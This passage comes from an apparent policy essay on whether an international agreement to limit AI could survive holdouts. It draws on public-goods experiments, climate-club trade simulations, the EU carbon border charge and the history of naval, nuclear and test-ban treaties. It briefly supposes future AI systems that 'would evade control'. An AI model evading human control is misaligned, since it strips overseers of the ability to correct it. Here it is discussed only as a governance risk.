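Between the second and third rows, the saving falls below 95 cents and groups stop succeeding. When the threshold is known, each player can see that their own chips are needed, so the game resembles an assurance game. When the threshold is uncertain, one player's chips change the odds only slightly, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma again. The ten players as a group would still do best to buy enough chips to be safe.

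This is discouraging for AI because nobody knows at what level of capability control would fail, and estimates differ by much more than the range that stopped these groups from succeeding. Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, in *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, found that uncertainty did the most harm when players didn't know how likely each possible threshold was, a situation much like the debate about AI. They also found that groups coped better if players showed early that they were willing to contribute and share the burden fairly.

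Repeated play weakens the result somewhat. Hurlstone and colleagues ran a ten-round version with 240 people in groups of six, each starting with $40. A group that fell short of the threshold lost 90% of what its members had left. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. Others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240, and some of these received an unexpected warning in round 6 that narrowed the range.

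| What players knew | Average group contribution | Groups that gave at least $120 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold is $120 | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 30% |
| Narrowed to $84 to $156 | $109 | 40% |
| Narrowed to $108 to $132 | $124 | 70% |

Cooperation weakened under uncertainty, but even the groups that never got a warning gave about nine times the $11 that the paper's model predicts for self-interested players. The narrow warning raised contributions in the second half of the game, though with only ten groups in each row, the difference between 30% and 70% could be chance. Only two of the ten groups with the narrow warning gave the $132 that would have guaranteed their safety, although it would have cost each player just $22.

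A late warning about AI could have a similar effect if it were precise enough, for instance if tests showed that the next generation of systems would evade control. But the players in this experiment still had half the game left when the warning came, and none had fallen behind the others by contributing early.

Groups can also recover from an unequal start. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment by Tavoni and colleagues in which the software made three of six players contribute the maximum for three rounds while the other three contributed nothing. When the players were then free to choose, those who had given nothing, and so had more money left, still gave much less than the others. But groups avoided catastrophe far more often when players could announce pledges, because the richer players promised to make up the difference and the others believed them. Everyone's contributions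 were public, so the players did not need to inspect one another.

### Coalitions that refuse to start without everyone

Unlike these designs, *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl, 2009) includes a treaty that some players can join while others stay out. In groups of four, each player first decided whether to join an institution that would make its members contribute in full. The institution was then set up only if everyone who had joined voted for it. Players who stayed out could contribute any amount.

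In one version, each token contributed returned 0.4 tokens to each of the four players. If three members contribute one token each, everyone receives 1.2, so each member gains 0.2 and an outsider who gives nothing gains 1.2. Three members can therefore profit without the fourth, and a coalition of three should last by the stability test in Barrett's theory. In another version, the return was 0.65, and two members were enough to profit.

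Groups mostly set up the institution when all four players had joined. Players often voted down smaller institutions that would have been profitable for them, apparently because they didn't want to support a free rider. Barrett's theory rules out the threat to reject such institutions, but these players carried it out, and it gave the fourth player a good reason to join.

This works like a minimum participation clause set at full membership. *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* let players choose the threshold themselves and similarly found that groups did better when the most efficient agreement included everybody than when it allowed some players to stay out.

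Resentment of free riders helps when the holdout can still be persuaded to join, but when the holdout will stay out regardless, resentment destroys a partial agreement that would have made its members better off. It is unclear whether governments would act like these players. A cabinet may be less swayed by resentment than a student, but voters and legislators may object strongly to a treaty that does not bind a rival.

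### Trade that depends on contributing

Instead of refusing to start, members can penalize those who stay out. Barrett and Dannenberg have also studied coercive trade agreements in the laboratory, which tie the gains from trade to the supply of a public good. This link turns a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem.

In the coalition theory's example of ten states, a state that joins has a net loss of 1.5, because it loses 2.5 by holding back and gains 1. Suppose that a state gains 0.4 from trading with any one other state, and that members trade only with members and outsiders only with outsiders.

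| Other states that have joined | Trade gained or lost by joining | Total gain from joining |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.6 | −5.1 |
| 4 | −0.4 | −1.9 |
| 6 | 1.2 | −0.3 |
| 7 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 3.6 | 2.1 |

A state now wants to join if at least seven others have joined, and to stay out otherwise. Either all ten join or none does, and both outcomes are Nash equilibria. Without the link, every state would prefer to stay out no matter how many others joined.

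Even with linkage, states can't be sure which of the two outcomes to expect, and the large groups in van Huyck and colleagues' experiments show how badly people can coordinate in that situation. If the attempt fails with five states in and five out, each state also loses 2 in trade with the other side. The members can lower that risk by announcing the link but applying it only after the seventh or eighth state has signed.

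### Free riders who can't use their winnings

In nearly all of these experiments, a player who contributes little earns more than the others or lowers their earnings, but can't use the money against them. In an AI race, a holdout may gain the means to dominate the states that held back. Players who face only free riding can forgive an early defector, keep cooperating despite two holdouts, or wait for a fourth member without falling behind permanently. The results therefore probably overstate how well a partial agreement would hold together among rivals.

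Competition doesn't always make groups less cooperative. Riedl and colleagues mention a 2002 experiment by Bornstein, Gneezy and Nagel in which groups in a weakest-link game were more likely to reach high effort if they had to outperform another group. High effort helped groups win that contest. Competition has the opposite effect in Polborn's model of AI developers, where carelessness helps a developer win.

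*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* comes closer to the AI case because its players are rivals in a race. Players who fell behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. If states behave similarly, a holdout far behind the members may take more risks, and members may drop their precautions if the holdout overtakes them. But the experiment had only two players, so it could not include a coalition and an outsider.

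Riedl and colleagues also cite an experiment in which teams coordinated better than individual players. This may be encouraging for states, which decide through committees and delegations. The stakes are harder to reproduce in a laboratory, since a government that misjudges a rival could lose its security.

An experimenter could add positional advantage to a coalition game by letting every outsider take a fixed sum from every member. In theory, this change raises the number of members needed. In Kosfeld and colleagues' experiment, players often refused to go ahead without everyone even though outsiders took nothing from them, so real people might insist on full membership in this game.

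## Climate simulations of clubs, tariffs and leakage

The trade penalty needed to bring a state into an agreement depends on what that state would give up by joining, which can't be learned from laboratory games. Climate economists estimate it with calibrated models. These combine the equations of coalition theory with real figures for each country's output, emissions and trade to compute which countries would join an agreement and how much it would achieve. Governments in these models always choose the option with the largest economic benefit, so the results are better evidence about the size of incentives than about politics.

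### A tariff on everything from outside

The best-known of these models is in Nordhaus's *Climate Clubs* (2015). It divides the world into 15 regions, some of them single countries, such as the United States, China and India. A region acting alone counts only its own share of the harm from its emissions. If a ton of carbon dioxide does $25 of damage worldwide, a country with a tenth of the world economy does best by charging its polluters $2.50 a ton. Given the actual sizes of economies, Nordhaus calculates that the average carbon price without cooperation would be about 12% of the level that is best for the world.

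His remedy is a club whose members charge at least an agreed carbon price at home and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members, regardless of the carbon emitted in making the goods. He assumes that governments amend trade law to allow the tariff and forbid retaliation.

In one example the carbon price is $25 a ton, the other rich countries have joined, and the United States is deciding whether to follow. The figures are in billions of dollars a year.

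| | United States joins | United States stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of cutting its emissions | −11.9 | −0.3 |
| Benefit from everyone's cuts | 10.7 | 7.3 |
| **Total without a tariff** | **−1.2** | **7.0** |
| Effect of a 4% tariff on its trade | 36.7 | −15.6 |
| **Total with the tariff** | **35.5** | **−8.6** |

A tariff changes the United States from being $8.2 billion better off outside the club to being $44.1 billion better off inside it. Much of that change is the $36.7 billion it earns from tariffs on the regions still outside, and this income shrinks as they join. If the other 14 regions are all members, staying out under a 2% tariff costs the United States about $10 billion a year, only a little more than the $8.2 billion it saves.

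Nordhaus ran the model with four carbon prices and with tariffs from 0% to 10%.

| Carbon price per ton | Cut in world emissions if all join | Who joins |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | All 15 regions at a tariff of 2% or more |
| $25 | 18% | Nine regions at 1%, all 15 at 2% or more |
| $50 | 36% | About three regions at 2%, 13 at 6% |
| $100 | 72% | About four regions at 9%, never all 15 |

If the tariff is zero, no region joins at any carbon price. When Nordhaus started the simulation with the countries that had accepted binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol and set no penalty for leaving, the agreement unraveled every time. In the earlier ten-state example, three states stayed together because the other two would have given up if one had left. In Nordhaus's simulation, by contrast, the remaining members keep charging the agreed carbon price, so without a tariff a region that leaves loses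 only the small benefit it gets from its own cuts.

The tariff fails at a carbon price of $100 because the cost of membership rises much faster than the price. Doubling the price doubles the cut in emissions, and in this model the cost of cutting rises with the square of the cut. The $8.2 billion that the United States saves by staying out at $25 would therefore grow sixteenfold at $100, to about $130 billion. The cost of being shut out doesn't depend on the carbon price. Even if that cost rose in proportion to the tariff, a 10% tariff would cost the United States only about $50 billion.

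A high target carbon price can achieve less than a moderate one. At medium tariffs, the world's average carbon price was lower with a $100 target than with a $50 target. Most regions preferred to pay the tariff rather than join at $100, and a small club's tariff does little damage to those outside it. The results at both targets changed considerably when Nordhaus varied the assumed cost of cutting emissions by a factor of three.

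Nordhaus (2021) returned to the problem in *Climate Club Futures* with a model that covers many periods. He found that neither trade penalties nor rapid progress in clean technology can produce deep emissions cuts alone, but the two together can. Penalties alone are too weak when cutting emissions is expensive, and without penalties countries still free ride when it is cheaper. If the same holds for AI, members who find a cheaper way to build safely would also make their penalties more effective, because a holdout would give up less by joining.

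### A committed core and holdouts that hit back

Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, drop the assumption that nobody retaliates. Their model covers 19 countries and regions and 18 industries, and includes trade in fuel and goods between them. A core of committed members moves first. The other countries then join or stay out, and those that stay out answer the members' trade penalties with their own. The aim is to find the highest carbon price at which every country joins.

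| Core members | Highest carbon price that everyone accepts | Cut in world emissions | Share of the best possible cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | $36 | 13.4% | 33% |
| EU and United States | $53 | 18.6% | 45% |
| EU, United States and China | $89 | 28.0% | 68% |

The best possible emissions cut is 41%, which would require a carbon price of $156 everywhere. If the EU and the United States form the core, Canada, Brazil, South Korea and Turkey are among the first to join because they trade heavily with the core. Their membership increases the penalties for staying out that the next group faces. China joins late, and Australia and India join last.

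These clubs seem to achieve less than Nordhaus's, which capture nearly all of the possible gain at $50 with a 5% tariff. But Nordhaus measures each club against its own target price, while Farrokhi and Lashkaripour measure theirs against $156. The prices themselves are close, since a core of the EU and the United States supports $53 in their model. Surprisingly, their penalties support no higher a price despite being much heavier, typically equivalent to a tariff of about 17%. Retaliation is probably part of the reason. Another is that they require every country to join, so the most reluctant one limits the price, whereas Nordhaus's $50 club does well even with two regions outside.

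One test of the model compared its predictions with how emissions responded to the carbon tax changes countries made between 2014 and 2022. The prediction errors showed no significant link to the size of the tax changes, which is reassuring but weak evidence with only 19 observations. Nobody has tested the part of the model that matters most here, the decision to join a club, because no government has faced that choice.

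### How much leaks out

The *leakage rate* is the rise in holdouts' emissions divided by the fall in members' emissions. If members cut 100 tons and holdouts emit 15 tons more as a result, the leakage rate is 15% and global emissions fall by 85 tons. Leakage can happen because factories move to places without a carbon price, and because fuel gets cheaper for holdouts when members burn less of it.

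Farrokhi and Lashkaripour simulate a world in which each government charges the carbon tax that best suits its own country. Emissions fall by 21% in the EU and 8% in China, but rise by 3.5% in Russia and 4.8% in Saudi Arabia, which hardly tax carbon. Weighted by each country's share of world emissions, the increases cancel about 10% of the cuts. This probably understates leakage, since some must also occur in countries whose emissions fall overall.

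A border carbon charge is meant to limit leakage by taxing imports according to the carbon emitted in making them. When every government in the simulation adds the border taxes that suit it best, world emissions fall by a further 1.3%, which closes only 3.4% of the gap between what governments do out of self-interest and what would be best for the world. Emissions increases in some countries now cancel about 13% of the cuts elsewhere, instead of 10%. Emissions rise by 7.1% in Russia and 11.5% in Saudi Arabia, because lower demand for energy elsewhere makes their fuel cheaper still. The border taxes also include ordinary tariffs that governments levy for profit, so the extra leakage doesn't come from the carbon charge alone.

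Farrokhi and Lashkaripour give two other reasons why border taxes do so little. A tax based on the average emissions of a country's whole industry gives no single firm a reason to cut its own, and most emissions come from goods and services that are rarely traded internationally. Transportation produces more than a quarter of the world's industrial emissions. Border taxes achieve far more when they are used as a threat to get governments to join the club, because members have to tax all of their own emissions.

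Leakage is harder to measure under real treaties than in simulations, because emissions in countries outside the Kyoto Protocol would have changed anyway as their economies grew. Economists have to estimate what those countries would have emitted without the treaty before attributing any rise in their emissions to it.

### Europe's border charge in its first year

The European Union now runs the largest real test of a carbon border charge. Its Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism applies to a few carbon-heavy goods, such as steel, cement, aluminum and fertilizer. European factories need a permit for each ton they emit but have received many permits free, as protection from foreign competitors with lower carbon costs. The border charge has been fully in force since January 2026 and is supposed to replace those free permits (Neder 2026, *A guide to the EU CBAM*).

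Importers haven't yet had to buy any certificates. They can start buying the ones they owe for 2026 on February 1, 2027, according to Silva (2026), in *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable*. Inspectors who check foreign factories' emissions could access the EU's registry only from September, according to The Brussels Times' *EU prepares for stricter carbon checks on imports with new guidance* (2026). Exporters already feel some effect. Das, in *EU’s carbon rules enter implementation phase, putting Indian MSMEs under pressure*, describes small Indian steel firms facing new paperwork, extra costs and weaker European demand.

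A foreign steelmaker pays the charge according to its emissions, whether or not its government has joined anything, so the charge isn't a club tariff. But it rewards governments that price carbon. In November the European Commission set out how importers can deduct carbon prices already paid abroad, and Haas (2026), in *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM*, notes that the rules explicitly recognize Turkey's emissions trading system. If making a ton of steel emits two tons of carbon dioxide and the European price is €80 per ton of carbon dioxide, the charge is €160. If the exporter's own country charges €30 per ton of carbon dioxide, the charge falls to €100 and that country keeps the other €60. Turkey may have had other reasons for its system, so its case only suggests that the charge leads governments to price carbon.

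The EU's governments and the European Parliament provisionally agreed on December 1, 2026 to strengthen the EU's carbon border charge, according to the Council of the EU's *Carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026). In July, however, the Commission had proposed changing the permit system to give European industry more free permits, and the lawmaker leading Parliament's work on the reform proposed the same in September. Neder (2026), in *EU ETS amendments*, written for the campaign group Sandbag, criticizes both plans as a loss of ambition. Members of an agreement may protect their own industries from its costs even when they have a tool to put pressure on outsiders.

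A full climate club remains a proposal. Nordhaus wanted new trade law for it, but *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem* (2026) proposes a club designed to fit existing World Trade Organization rules. Members would be free to choose how they cut emissions as long as the cuts were comparable.

### When members would rather keep others out

Climate agreements usually struggle to find enough members, but a solar geoengineering coalition can gain by keeping countries out. Solar geoengineering is so cheap that a few countries could cool the planet for everyone, as Weitzman's free-driver problem assumes. Ricke, Caldeira and Moreno-Cruz (2013), in *Strategic incentives for climate geoengineering coalitions to exclude broad participation*, think a single small country probably couldn't keep this up if great powers objected, but a strong enough coalition might. They estimated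 from climate model results how much cooling each region would want, and found that countries do best in the smallest coalition that is powerful enough to act.

Suppose five equally powerful countries want 0.2, 0.6, 1.0, 1.4 and 1.8 degrees of cooling, any three are strong enough to act, and a coalition settles on its members' average. The three countries that want the most cooling would choose 1.4 degrees. If they let in the country that wants 0.2, the average would fall to 1.1, so they have a reason to refuse it. The excluded country would still experience the 1.4 degrees of cooling.

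Excluded countries may respond. Finus and Furini (2022) describe research suggesting that if countries could cancel out each other's geoengineering, none could impose a temperature on the rest, and they would either cooperate or escalate against each other. In the model of Heyen, Horton and Moreno-Cruz, the outcome depends on how far apart the countries' preferred temperatures are. Finus and Furini add that fear of geoengineering's side effects could lead countries to cut emissions more, so that nobody resorts to it.

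An agreement to hold back on AI doesn't create this incentive to exclude new members, since each one adds restraint. A group of powers that agreed to build superintelligence together would be closer to the geoengineering case, because a cautious new member might slow the project down. The number of members therefore isn't directly comparable between the two kinds of agreement.

### What carries over to AI

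Leakage might even be negative for AI. Some chips and researchers would move to the holdout when members slow down, but a holdout that copies the members would also have less to copy, as in Gan's model. Suppose a holdout normally makes 12 months of progress a year, 8 of them from copying the members. The members halve their speed, giving up 6 months of progress a year, and in time the holdout's copying also halves. The holdout loses 4 months and gains 1 from the extra chips and staff, so it is 3 months slower and the leakage rate is −50%. The benefit comes late, because the holdout can first copy everything the members have already done. If the holdout did nearly all of its own research, the rate would be positive. The rate is also less informative for a weakest-link risk such as loss of control, where even a little extra work by a holdout could undo all of the members' restraint.

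Trade penalties look small compared with what a holdout might hope to gain from AI. In Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's simulation of a trade war, where every government taxes trade to its own advantage, Saudi Arabia loses the most, 3.9% of its real consumption, while the United States loses 0.3% and China 0.1%. A united club would hurt a lone holdout more than this trade war hurts the United States or China. But suppose a club's penalty cut a holdout's income by 4%, and the holdout thought winning the AI race would double its income for as long as the penalty lasted. It would do better to stay out if it thought this would raise its chance of winning by more than 4 percentage points, unless it also feared a catastrophe.

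A light penalty might hold together an AI club that asked only for safety tests before release, but a club that asked for a complete halt would need a far heavier one, as with the $100 carbon price in the climate simulations.

Refusing to sell chips to a holdout lowers its chance of winning, so the holdout loses more the more it values winning, whereas a tariff costs it the same however much it expects to gain from AI. But members that stop selling chips lose customers, so each has a reason to break the ban quietly. In these models a moderate tariff earns money for the countries that levy it, which is why Nordhaus thinks they would carry out their threat.

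Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's assumption about retaliation would probably be the first to fail if their model were applied to AI. Their holdouts can retaliate only with trade taxes, and the full club still forms. A rival in an AI race might cut off materials that the members' chip factories need, or sabotage their data centers. In the model, members also never have to carry out their threat, because every country joins. Against a holdout determined to race, members would have to keep up the penalty, and bear the retaliation, for as long as the race lasted.

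## Arms control treaties with rivals outside

A state outside an arms control treaty can build the weapon that the members have given up. This is much closer to what people fear about AI than the climate models, where a holdout can retaliate only by taxing trade. Governments have still signed such treaties with rivals outside, and some have lasted for decades.

| Treaty | Members | Main holdouts | What a threatened member could do | Outcome |
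|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington (1922) and London (1930) naval treaties | United States, Britain, Japan, France, Italy | Germany and the Soviet Union; France and Italy for some of the 1930 limits | From 1930, build more after telling the others | Battleship limits lasted until the end of 1936 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT, 1968) | Nearly every state | India, Pakistan, Israel, North Korea | Leave on three months' notice | Nine states have nuclear weapons today |
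| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty (1987) | United States, Soviet Union (later Russia) | China | Leave on six months' notice | Ended in 2019 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (1996) | 188 signatories | India, Pakistan and North Korea, which never signed | Leave on six months' notice, once the treaty is in force | Not in force, but widely observed |

### Battleships and the right to build more

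The Washington treaty capped each navy's total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). The United States and Britain could have 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. Members had to scrap ships they had already built or started, so the treaty changed what they did.

The countries outside the naval treaty were weak. The Treaty of Versailles allowed Germany only a few old battleships, and the Soviet Union was building almost nothing. A bigger problem was that members built more of the ships the treaty didn't limit. According to Pen & Sword's *Warships After London*, France and Japan did this to make up for having fewer capital ships.

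The London treaty of 1930 therefore limited cruisers, destroyers and submarines too, but France and Italy refused those limits. The three powers that accepted them added what became known as an escalator clause. A member could build more if new ships built by an outside power threatened its security, after telling the other two how much more and why. The others could then increase their own fleets in proportion.

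Britain and the United States could each have 150,000 tons of destroyers, and Japan 105,500. If Britain had added 15,000 tons in response to France, the United States could have added 15,000 and Japan 10,550. The ratios would have held, but the total increase would have been 2.7 times what Britain thought it needed. The clause let members exceed their limits without ending the agreement, but it also meant that one member's dispute with an outsider could lead the others to build more ships.

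Japan wanted naval parity and, after failing to get it, gave the two years' notice that the Washington treaty required in December 1934. Under the treaty's terms, one member's notice ended the limits for everyone. The United States, France and Britain signed a new *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* in March 1936 without Japan. It dropped the caps on total tonnage and limited only the size of ships and guns. It limited capital ships to 14-inch guns, or 16-inch guns if any of the Washington powers refused the lower limit, which Japan did. Members could also exceed the limits if an outsider built a larger ship.

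Using that last provision required negotiation because, according to the naval history site Navy General Board, nothing in the treaty raised the limit on a ship's displacement automatically. In 1938, after Japan declined to describe its plans, the members raised the limit from 35,000 tons to 45,000. They had correctly guessed that Japan was building beyond the old limit, but not by how much. Japan had already started the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons.

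Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, credit the naval treaties with restraining some arms spending for more than a decade. They think the main reason was that nobody could hide a battleship for long. Shipyards built them more or less in the open over several years, so spies and newspapers could track the work, and the treaties needed no inspectors. Britain's navy thought small cheating on tonnage might go unnoticed but wouldn't matter much.

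### Inspections that help an attacker

Most weapons are easier to hide than battleships, but a state can still prove that it is keeping a promise by letting the other side inspect. Coe and Vaynman therefore argue that fear of secret cheating can't by itself explain why arms treaties are so rare. They argue that treaties are rare because inspections reveal too much. Someone who checks a military base for banned missiles also learns how the base is defended and what other weapons it holds. If a treaty needs extensive inspection to be trusted, the inspected state may be safer without it.

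Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that watches it. Leaving out discounting of the future, the first state keeps its promise if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

λ is the chance that one round of secret work produces the weapon, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that hasn't succeeded yet. S is the most the state can get from the agreement for complying, G is what it would gain from the weapon, and k is what it gives up to try. In the table, S is 10, G is 40 and k is 1.

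| Chance that a round of secret work succeeds | Detection needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5% |
| 10% | 22% |
| 20% | 63% |

Suppose that inspectors with enough access to catch half of all attempts to cheat would also learn enough to make a surprise attack worthwhile. Agreements on the two slower weapons are then possible, but no level of inspection works for the fastest one, because any inspection strict enough to stop the inspected state from cheating would also tempt the inspecting state to attack.

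Between the world wars, the powers that limited battleships failed to limit armies and air forces. A factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, and any country with conscription could expand its army quickly, so spying wasn't enough to verify limits. Inspections had worked in defeated Germany, where the victors imposed them. But Britain refused them for itself because they would reveal that its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and France might then have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it. The United States worried that Japan would learn too much from inspections about the defenses of the Philippines.

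Iraq is the most harmful case. Saddam Hussein had suspended his weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections, mostly at his palaces and at the office that ran his personal security. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, and the United States was backing attempts to overthrow him. Recordings of his meetings show officials discussing whether the inspectors' requests endangered the regime. American leaders took his refusals as evidence that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

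The recordings make this good evidence about Iraq. It is harder to say how much of the world's arming the trade-off explains. Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their three cases account for almost 40% of global arming over two centuries, but that figure covers all the arming in those races, not just the part a treaty could have prevented.

The model also has no third state. Members of an agreement have to consider that a rival outside it may obtain whatever inspectors learn. This was part of Britain's worry in the 1930s, since the facts it wanted to keep from France would have interested Germany even more.

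### A missile treaty that China never joined

The INF Treaty shows that better-designed inspections can ease the trade-off between detecting cheating and protecting military secrets. It banned land-based missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometers, which sat on mobile launchers that satellites could easily miss. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realized that they couldn't accept such inspections either, because Soviet inspectors would have seen stealth technology and radar. In the second round of talks, the United States proposed intrusive inspections of only one factory, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles. Both sides signed knowing that some cheating could go undetected. They then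 destroyed almost 2,700 missiles, so this treaty also changed its members' conduct.

China was not a party to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty and built up a large force of the missiles it banned. In 2017 the American commander in the Pacific told Congress that about 95% of China's missiles would have violated the treaty if China had been a member. The official reason for the American withdrawal in 2019 was that Russia had deployed a banned missile, which Russia denied. But in October 2018, when President Trump announced the plan to withdraw, he said the United States would build these weapons unless both Russia and China agreed not to. Because a member's violation and an outsider's buildup both gave the United States a reason to leave, nobody can say whether either alone would have ended the treaty.

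The INF Treaty made the problem worse because it had no exception for threats from outsiders. The London naval treaty let a member that felt threatened by an outsider build a specified number of extra ships and remain a member. Under the INF Treaty, the United States could not deploy even a few of the banned missiles in Asia while keeping the ban in Europe. For three decades it relied instead on missiles launched from ships and aircraft, which the treaty allowed, and this made China's absence easier to tolerate. When American officials decided that these missiles were no longer enough, their only lawful choice was to leave the treaty.

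China's absence now affects limits on long-range nuclear weapons as well. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START* reports that Trump declined Vladimir Putin's offer to keep its main limits for another year and said he wanted a format that included China. China has far fewer warheads than either country, but it is adding to them quickly. An outsider's buildup can worry members long before the outsider catches up.

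### Who would have built the bomb anyway

Only a handful of states remain outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The five members that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 promise to negotiate toward disarmament. The other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept international inspections, and in return they get help with civilian nuclear technology. France and China stayed out until 1992, but they were among the five, so they could join without giving up their weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel would have to disarm to join. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003, and tested its first bomb in 2006.

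The number of states in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is weak evidence of whether it works, because many members never wanted the bomb. Costa Rica, which has no army, gave up nothing by joining. South Africa had built six bombs but dismantled them before it joined in 1991, so its membership confirmed a decision it had already made. The treaty is more likely to have restrained South Korea, which was pursuing a bomb in the early 1970s and ratified the treaty in 1975 under heavy American pressure, though the pressure may have mattered more than the treaty.

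Simple comparisons of members with non-members can't separate these cases. Suppose that 90 of 100 states have no interest in a bomb and ten do, and that each of the ten has a 50% chance of starting a program. If only the 90 join, half of the non-members start programs and no member does, although the treaty has achieved nothing. If four of the ten interested states also join and the treaty stops them, it has prevented two programs. In both cases, the comparison shows half of the non-members and none of the members starting programs.

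*Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reviews 13 statistical studies of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Six found less proliferation among members, and seven found mixed results or no significant link. The review rates *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, as the most credible. Fuhrmann and Lupu estimated how likely each country was to ratify in each year, then compared members with otherwise similar non-members. They estimated that a country's chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members.

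That is a large difference, but governments that want a bomb have reason to hide their intentions, and statistical matching cannot account for factors nobody recorded. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that hidden differences between states would have to be quite large to reverse their result. Smaller ones could still shrink it. Because states did not join at random, CSIS thinks the question may never have a definite statistical answer.

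Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argue that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty worked because the United States and the Soviet Union acted together to coerce reluctant states. Neither wanted its allies to have their own bombs, and each could trust the other to share the burden of coercion. But they could coerce only a few states, so the bargain had to satisfy most of the rest. In terms of coalition theory, rewards brought in the states that had little to lose by joining, which left fewer for the superpowers to threaten.

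Historians have questioned parts of this account. In a review in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald 2017), Leopoldo Nuti argues that the superpowers cooperated mainly because each could now destroy the other and both wanted to stabilize Europe, where the Soviet Union worried about a nuclear-armed West Germany. He also thinks both governments put other strategic aims ahead of nonproliferation when the two conflicted. For example, Harold Brown, the American defense secretary, said his government still objected to Pakistan's nuclear program but would "set that aside for the time being." When Israel, South Africa and Pakistan went ahead, the United States pressed them to keep their weapons hidden and not to test them. It could no longer prevent these holdouts from having the bomb, but it could make their neighbors less likely to want one.

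American promises to defend allies served the same purpose, since a protected state has less need of its own bomb. AMC Insights (2026), from a disarmament research center at Uppsala University, warns that these guarantees are weakening and notes that Poland's prime minister has suggested his country might consider nuclear weapons. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* describes a similar decline in cooperation among the great powers.

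In May 2026, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference failed for the third consecutive time to agree on a final document, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). The United States insisted on a sentence about Iran never acquiring nuclear weapons. Iran refused and objected that the text no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites, which were under international inspection. Coe and Vaynman had noted that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran opened reactors and centrifuge plants to inspectors but not military bases, where inspectors might have gathered targeting information. Even if inspection reports played no part in the later attacks, other governments have seen that accepting inspectors doesn't protect a site from bombing.

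### A test ban that waits for nine states

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty can take effect only when 44 named states have ratified it, and nine of them haven't. India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel signed without ratifying, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Each of the nine can block the treaty, as Russia could once block the Kyoto Protocol, and the other states can't amend the list until the treaty is in force.

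The test ban has had most of its practical effect without legally entering into force. In the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), the group's director, Daryl Kimball, says that no state is openly violating the treaty, after an era of more than 2,000 nuclear explosions. The number of signatures again exaggerates how many governments changed their behavior. Of the 188 signatories, only the five original nuclear powers had ever openly tested a bomb. The Soviet Union, Britain and the United States had stopped by 1992, so the treaty confirmed a halt they had already begun. France and China finished their last series of tests in 1996, just before the treaty opened for signature.

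India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so six times between 2006 and 2017, but none of the five established nuclear powers resumed testing in response. They had little to gain from it. The United States had carried out more than 1,000 tests, and Kimball argues that no major nuclear power needs more. A few tests by a newcomer didn't narrow the gap in testing much, and a new round of tests might have helped the United States less than China, which had carried out only 45.

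An accusation against another major power is harder to ignore. The United States says that China conducted a secret nuclear test in 2020 and that Russia has also carried out very small ones. Lederer (2026) reports in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* that both deny it. Trump has threatened to resume American testing. On-site inspections could help settle the matter, but the test ban treaty allows them only once it is in force. The clause meant to protect members from outsiders therefore also prevents members from inspecting each other.

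The nuclear powers could fill part of the gap without waiting for the nine. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the American agency that maintains nuclear warheads, suggested that the United States, Russia and China let each other use radiation detectors to monitor certain permitted experiments. Like the sensor at the missile factory, the detectors could confirm one fact, that no chain reaction had sustained itself, while presumably revealing little about the weapon's design.

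### When members could live with an outsider

In these cases, members could tolerate a holdout as long as they could notice and respond before it became a threat. The *Yamato* took four years to build. If a rival had spotted such a ship after a year and needed three and a half years to build an equal, it would have been behind for only six months, and it had older battleships to cover that period. The American lead in nuclear testing left even more time to respond. China's intermediate-range missiles were easy to notice, but the treaty barred its members from responding in kind.

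Members of an AI agreement could respond quickly if they kept their chips and staff ready. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, suggests requiring four months' notice for leaving an AI agreement, based on the fastest that a frontier data center has been built so far. With the eight-month lead from the first section's example, members who needed four months to respond would have to discover a holdout's effort within the first four. A member bound by a long notice period might see the danger in time but still be unable to act.

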